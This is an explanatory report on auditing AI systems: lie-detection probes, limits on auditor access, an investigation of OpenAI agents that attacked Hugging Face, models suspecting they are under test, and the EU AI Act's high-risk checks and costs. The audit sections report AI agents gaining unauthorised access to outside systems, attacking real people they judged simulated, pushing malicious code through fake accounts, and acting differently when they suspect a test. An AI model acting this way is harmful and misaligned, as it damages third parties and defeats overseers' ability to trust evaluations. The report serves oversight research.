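The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With every layer and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, a user says they plan to build a weapon and asks a multiple-choice question, and the model deliberately picks a wrong answer. Probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance in that setting. For probes that had access to hidden layers, more training transcripts slightly worsened detection of new kinds of lie on average. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of being instructed to deceive, which are missing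 when a model lies for another reason.

They present the three tasks as illustrations and warn that the curves won't hold for every audit. Two tasks used tiny classifiers and invented data, and the third used benchmark transcripts and a single audit question. Those transcripts covered only about 300 training statements per model, so the largest sets mostly added new replies about old statements. With more varied data, an auditor might have needed less access. The published curves show the best of 64 runs for each combination, but an auditor gets only one run, so the averages in the table are a fairer guide.

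### Why companies limit access

Companies resist giving auditors access mainly to protect trade secrets and private information. Their concern is plausible. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which outsiders used ordinary queries to infer a model's design, extract text from its training data, train a rival model on its answers or get around its safeguards.

The experiment on lies suggests a possible compromise, because the probe did not use the weights or even a complete set of activations. For each reply, the researchers averaged a hidden layer's activations over all the words and compressed the result from several thousand numbers to 256. A company could give an auditor only those 256 numbers. It would still want to know what a competitor could learn from them. The auditor would need some assurance that the numbers came from the right reply, since the second task involves substituting another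 one.

Another solution is to let auditors work inside the company, where they can see more without taking material away. This works better for a few trusted evaluators than for many independent ones, and the company still sets the terms of access.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. Three outsiders investigated at OpenAI's offices. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they had to work with.

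The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models were involved and whether the agents had concealed their actions. The visit was planned for two days but lasted six in total because OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. OpenAI provided 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 in free credits running an OpenAI model to analyse these records.

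Outsiders who depend on a company's data need to know whether any is missing. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from a message board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

The auditors had plenty of data and computing power but too little time to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 70 years of full-time work to finish them all. Goyal and colleagues mention audit length as a resource their method could cover, but they didn't vary it.

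The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. But they think the investigation would have been impossible in six days without this help.

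The investigators also lacked access to the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but they couldn't change the instructions to see whether the agents would attack again, and more transcripts would be a poor substitute for that experiment.

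The agreement also excluded some important questions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much damage the attack had done, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.

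Preparing for an outside investigation can expose gaps in a company's own work before the investigators see anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, more than any visiting team could have read, and found no other cases as serious.

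### When a model suspects a test

Behavioural audits rely on a model acting in tests much as it does in real use. If it behaves differently whenever it classifies a query as a test, more queries won't correct the error, because they will also measure its test behaviour.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

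Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tests and sees no misconduct. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of misconduct is 0.3 percent. But if the model suspected it was being tested in 960 of them, and that suspicion could have changed its behavior, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The limit is then 3/40, or 7.5 percent. At the same rate of suspicion, the auditor would need 25,000 tests with no misconduct to bring the limit back to 0.3 percent.

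This calculation is pessimistic, because a model can suspect it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would. Researchers with access to the model's internals can look for signs that the suspicion affected its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 percent for an earlier model, Opus 5. In those transcripts, the internal readings linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a specific choice it made. cheema complains that Anthropic reported little about whether the belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which readers would need to know to adjust the results.

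A model may behave better in a test because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody real can get hurt. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

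A model's suspicion that it is being tested therefore weakens a good result more than a bad one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. An auditor who saw only the models' actions could not tell which explanation was right.

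### What an auditor may conclude

An auditor with limited resources can still produce a reliable report by limiting its conclusions to what the auditor could test. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) argue that an auditor must judge whether the evidence is adequate for a specific claim and state the limits of that judgement. The claim should name the system, the behaviour, the conditions and the standard to be met. They add that the cost of testing limits how strong the evidence can be. They asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 such requirements drawn from earlier research, and 81 percent of the ratings expressed agreement, but nobody has yet tested the requirements in real audits.

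An auditor could justifiably conclude that the lie detector recognises instructed lies about simple facts in one version of Llama, with an AUC of 0.98. The results on new kinds of lie show that a general claim that it recognises lies would go well beyond the evidence. In a behavioural audit, the auditor could report no misconduct in 1,000 tests and add that the model suspected it was being tested in 960 of them.

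Some evaluators already disclose the limits of their reviews. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers state at the outset that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, that their review is "relatively lightweight", and that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. Readers can therefore tell that the reviewers assessed the company's written case and did not test the model themselves.

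A company could exploit this practice by granting little access, receiving a narrow but favourable report, and advertising it as general approval. The auditor can make that harder by listing the important questions that remain open and the resource that was missing for each. Sometimes the auditor should decline to reach any conclusion. For example, Goyal and colleagues' probes did no better than guessing at whether a developer had switched the answers when it provided only yes-or-no decisions. In that situation, a report of "no evidence of manipulation" would be true but uninformative.

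## The European Union's checks on high-risk AI systems

The auditors who visited OpenAI saw only what the company agreed to show them. A law can instead require checks on a whole class of systems. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the first comprehensive law of this kind. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few uses, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, and places most of its demands on the level below, "high-risk" systems. Once these rules apply, a company may sell a new high-risk system only after someone has checked it.

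### What makes a system high-risk

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a system can become high-risk. First, it can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must check before sale under existing EU law. Lifts and many medical devices are examples. Second, it can have a use listed under one of eight areas, which include hiring, education, law enforcement, biometric identification and critical infrastructure.

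Neither route depends on the size of the model. A set of decision trees with 66 inputs can be high-risk if it warns of sepsis, while a language model with a trillion parameters isn't high-risk if it only drafts letters. (The Act has separate rules for the makers of general-purpose models.)

Cars and aircraft fall largely outside these checks. The EU plans to write similar requirements into its laws on vehicles and aviation, but Jacobs and colleagues found no timetable. Until it does, the Act adds little to the oversight of driverless cars or collision-avoidance networks.

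The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, narrowing the definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts unless its failure would endanger people. A use on the list can also be exempt from the high-risk level if it poses no significant risk, for example because the system only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, makes this judgement itself but must document its reasons and register the system. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Parliament and the Council kept a shorter version.

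### What the provider must do, and who checks it

A company that sells a program for ranking job applications, for example, must identify the risks, make sure that its training and test data meet quality criteria, and look for bias. The program must keep logs and allow a person to oversee it. The company must also write technical documentation, tell employers how to use the program, and show that it is accurate, robust and secure. Finally, the company needs a plan for monitoring the program after sale and a quality management system, which is a set of procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products.

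The Act states these requirements in general terms and doesn't specify how accurate a high-risk system must be. Harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail. The law presumes that a provider who follows these standards meets the requirements they cover.

Either the provider or a notified body then assesses whether the system complies. Notified bodies are mostly private testing and certification organisations. *Notification*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that an authority must verify each body and report it to the Commission and the other member states before the body may assess AI systems.

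| System | Who assesses it | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems on the list | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or official specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses on the list, such as hiring or critical infrastructure | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and similar products | Usually a notified body, under the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |
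| AI in machinery | Set by machinery law, which must adopt matching requirements | 2 August 2028 |

Whether a high-risk AI system needs an outside assessment doesn't depend very closely on how dangerous it is. A company that sells an AI safety component for an electricity network may do its own assessment, while a small medical device can need an outside one.

For products, Jacobs and colleagues criticised the original Act, under which some notified bodies would have examined the AI system without auditing the company's procedures. They also criticised the Commission's draft amendment, which could have let some bodies audit only the procedures. The final text requires both checks, along with continued surveillance of the quality management system.

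### Why the EU postponed the rules

The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The omnibus postponed them by 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date for the listed uses.

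The official reasons for the delay are that standards and guidance were late and that member states were slow to set up the authorities that enforce the Act. Parliament and the Council concluded that keeping the original date would have risked a significant increase in costs. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 also cited delays in designating the bodies that carry out assessments. The Commission wanted the rules to start once standards or other support were ready, but the final law sets fixed dates, so the rules are due to apply even if the standards are late again.

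### What compliance costs

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated costs for the Commission from the time that each new task would take. For an average system that costs €170,000 to develop, the results were:

| Requirement | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and records | €4,390 |
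| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |

These add up to €29,277, or 17 percent of the development cost. The Commission counted only €6,000 to €7,000 per system, or about 4 percent. It left out robustness and accuracy because a competent company would test those anyway, and human oversight because the customer pays for it. It also assumed that companies already did about a third of the remaining work.

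A table in the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* puts the extra cost of outside assessment at €3,000 to €7,500 for the review of one system and €1,000 to €2,000 a day for audits of the quality management system. It also puts the cost of human oversight at €5,000 to €8,000 a year. If 700 hospitals used the same model and each spent that much on oversight, together they would pay €3.5 to €5.6 million a year, hundreds of times the provider's one-off cost.

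Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for systems already subject to product-safety rules. This is well above the 2021 estimate, even with an outside review included. Counting all five requirements in full would give roughly this range, but Mills doesn't explain how the Commission arrived at it, so the figure is best treated as unconfirmed.

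Critics in industry expected far higher costs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the total at more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the Commission's cost study, called this factually incorrect and suspected that the critics had multiplied the 17 percent by the highest forecast of all AI investment. A Commission official similarly objected in Tech Monitor that the requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up at most 5 to 15 percent of all AI systems. For its highest forecast of €65 billion invested in 2025, 17 percent of all AI investment is €11 billion, but 17 percent of the high-risk share is €0.6 to €1.7 billion.

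The critics have a better case on the quality management system. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Ben Mueller, who wrote the think tank's study, says that setting one up costs hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already have one. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices but less so for a start-up that sells hiring software. At €200,000, a new quality management system would cost about 30 times as much as the other extra work on a single product. The omnibus now lets small and medium-sized companies meet some of these requirements more simply. Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, also objected that the Commission had ignored the cost of small firms deciding not to invest in AI.

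Nobody has an official count of high-risk systems, but the Commission's assumptions imply one. It forecast €30 to €65 billion of AI investment in 2025. At €170,000 per system, that would pay for about 176,000 to 382,000 systems, of which 8,800 to 57,000 would be high-risk. The total cost to providers would then be:

| Cost per system | 8,800 systems | 57,000 systems |
|---|---|---|
| €6,000–7,000 (extra work only) | €53–62 million | €340–400 million |
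| €29,277 (all five requirements) | €258 million | €1.7 billion |
| €23,850–40,400 (reported by Mills) | €210–356 million | €1.4–2.3 billion |

The highest result is more than 40 times the lowest. The number of systems and the cost of each contribute about equally to this uncertainty. The estimated number of systems may also be out of date, because AI now writes much of the code for new software. If a typical system cost €17,000 to develop instead of €170,000, the same investment would produce ten times as many systems to check.

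### Who will do the checking

The Commission assumed that about 5 percent of all AI systems would need an outside assessment, which is 8,800 to 19,000 a year on the same forecast. It expected each documentation review to take 1 to 2.5 days, so 40 to 220 full-time reviewers working 220 days a year could do them all. But the Stanford audit of two hospital models took an average of 115 hours per setting. If each assessment took that long, Europe would need about 500 to 1,200 reviewers.

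Those totals seem manageable for the whole EU, but they give little indication of how long companies will wait. The Stanford audit took months, and most of that time was spent waiting. In Europe, some of the waiting may come before any review begins. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies for AI-enabled medical devices.

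*Article 35* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to keep a public list of notified bodies and what each may assess. Counting only the bodies designated for AI would currently understate capacity, because the omnibus temporarily lets bodies that already assess medical devices and other products assess the AI in them too, if they meet certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028, about six months before the rules for products take effect. A rush of applications near the deadline could cause another delay.

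A notified body for AI also needs an unusual combination of skills, because it must assess both management systems and technical systems and know the product. Jacobs and colleagues point out that organisations accredited only to audit management systems aren't competent to assess technical systems, while inspection bodies aren't competent to assess management systems. An experienced ventilator tester may never have tested a neural network. The omnibus therefore introduces codes that show which products and which kinds of AI each body is qualified to assess.

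Outside the EU, Britain has identified a similar shortage. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that more than 524 companies sell AI assurance, services that measure and evaluate whether AI systems are trustworthy. These companies added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. But independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market and face many barriers, so its size is a poor measure of how many independent audits the country could carry out. The department thinks the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. That would require growth of about 30 percent a year for 11 years, and the new firms would have to find qualified staff at the same pace.

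### How the Act limits the work, and what it misses

Risk tiers save the most work, because if 5 to 15 percent of systems are high-risk, the other 85 to 95 percent need no assessment under the Act. But a harmful system can end up in the wrong tier. Jacobs and colleagues object that the product route relies on older laws, most of which legislators wrote without AI in mind. If a manufacturer replaces a simple safety device with a neural network, the product may become more dangerous, but the AI doesn't count as high-risk unless the old law required an outside check. They also found that most custom-made medical devices can be exempt from outside checks even when a mistake could kill the patient, and then none of the high-risk rules apply to the AI in them.

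For most listed uses, providers can assess their own systems without a notified body, but even an honest self-assessment can be wrong. For example, an outside assessor might have questioned the definition of sepsis behind Epic's published figures for its first sepsis model. Jacobs and colleagues add that under self-assessment, no one is required to check later that the company follows its own procedures.

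Harmonised standards could make both kinds of assessment faster, because assessors wouldn't have to decide from scratch what "accurate" or "robust" means for each system. The makers of biometric systems and some products may also assess themselves if they apply standards that cover all the requirements, so late standards mean more work for notified bodies. But assessors who rely on a standard may miss whatever it omits. If a standard required only good average accuracy, for example, a model could pass despite being inaccurate for a small group of patients.

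Providers must repeat the assessment only after a substantial modification. Monitoring after sale is supposed to catch drift and any harm from smaller changes. The rule is harder to apply to local tuning. If 95 hospital groups each tune a vendor's model on their own patients' data, counting tuning as a substantial modification would require 95 new assessments, while not counting it would leave one assessment covering 95 models that behave differently. In November 2025, the Commission said it was preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

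The exemption for older systems is more worrying. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a product before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A medical device that goes on sale in July 2028 could stay on the market for years. The exemption avoids a sudden backlog, but it gives companies a reason to postpone improvements, since a major change would bring the product under the new rules.

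AI tools could do some of the reviewers' reading. A language model can quickly check whether a document of several hundred pages covers every required topic and whether its figures agree. The omnibus already calls for the Commission's AI Office to provide a questionnaire, including through an automated tool, for organisations that must assess a system's effects on people's rights. But providers can use the same models to write their documentation, and a document can be complete and consistent even if the tests it describes were badly designed, so reviewers would still need to run some tests themselves.

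National authorities can also inspect systems already on sale, which may be the only outside check on self-assessed systems. The Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff, or 27 to 675 across the EU. If these staff spent all their time examining systems, at 115 hours each, they could get through about 450 to 11,000 a year.

Inspectors can estimate how common violations are by checking a random sample of systems. If they examined 300 systems and found no violations, then by the rule of three, probably no more than about 1 percent of all systems would break the rules. But 1 percent of 57,000 is 570 systems, and the sample wouldn't show which ones. Inspectors would find more violations by concentrating on complaints and reports of serious incidents, although they couldn't use those results to estimate the overall rate.

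Sampling can also deter companies whose systems inspectors never examine. Suppose a company could save €10,000 by ignoring the rules, and inspectors examine 1 percent of systems a year and always notice a violation. Ignoring the rules would then lose the company money on average if the fine were more than €1 million. Mills puts the maximum for most violations at €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, so the law allows fines of that size for large companies. Fines would do much less to prevent faults that the company doesn't know about.
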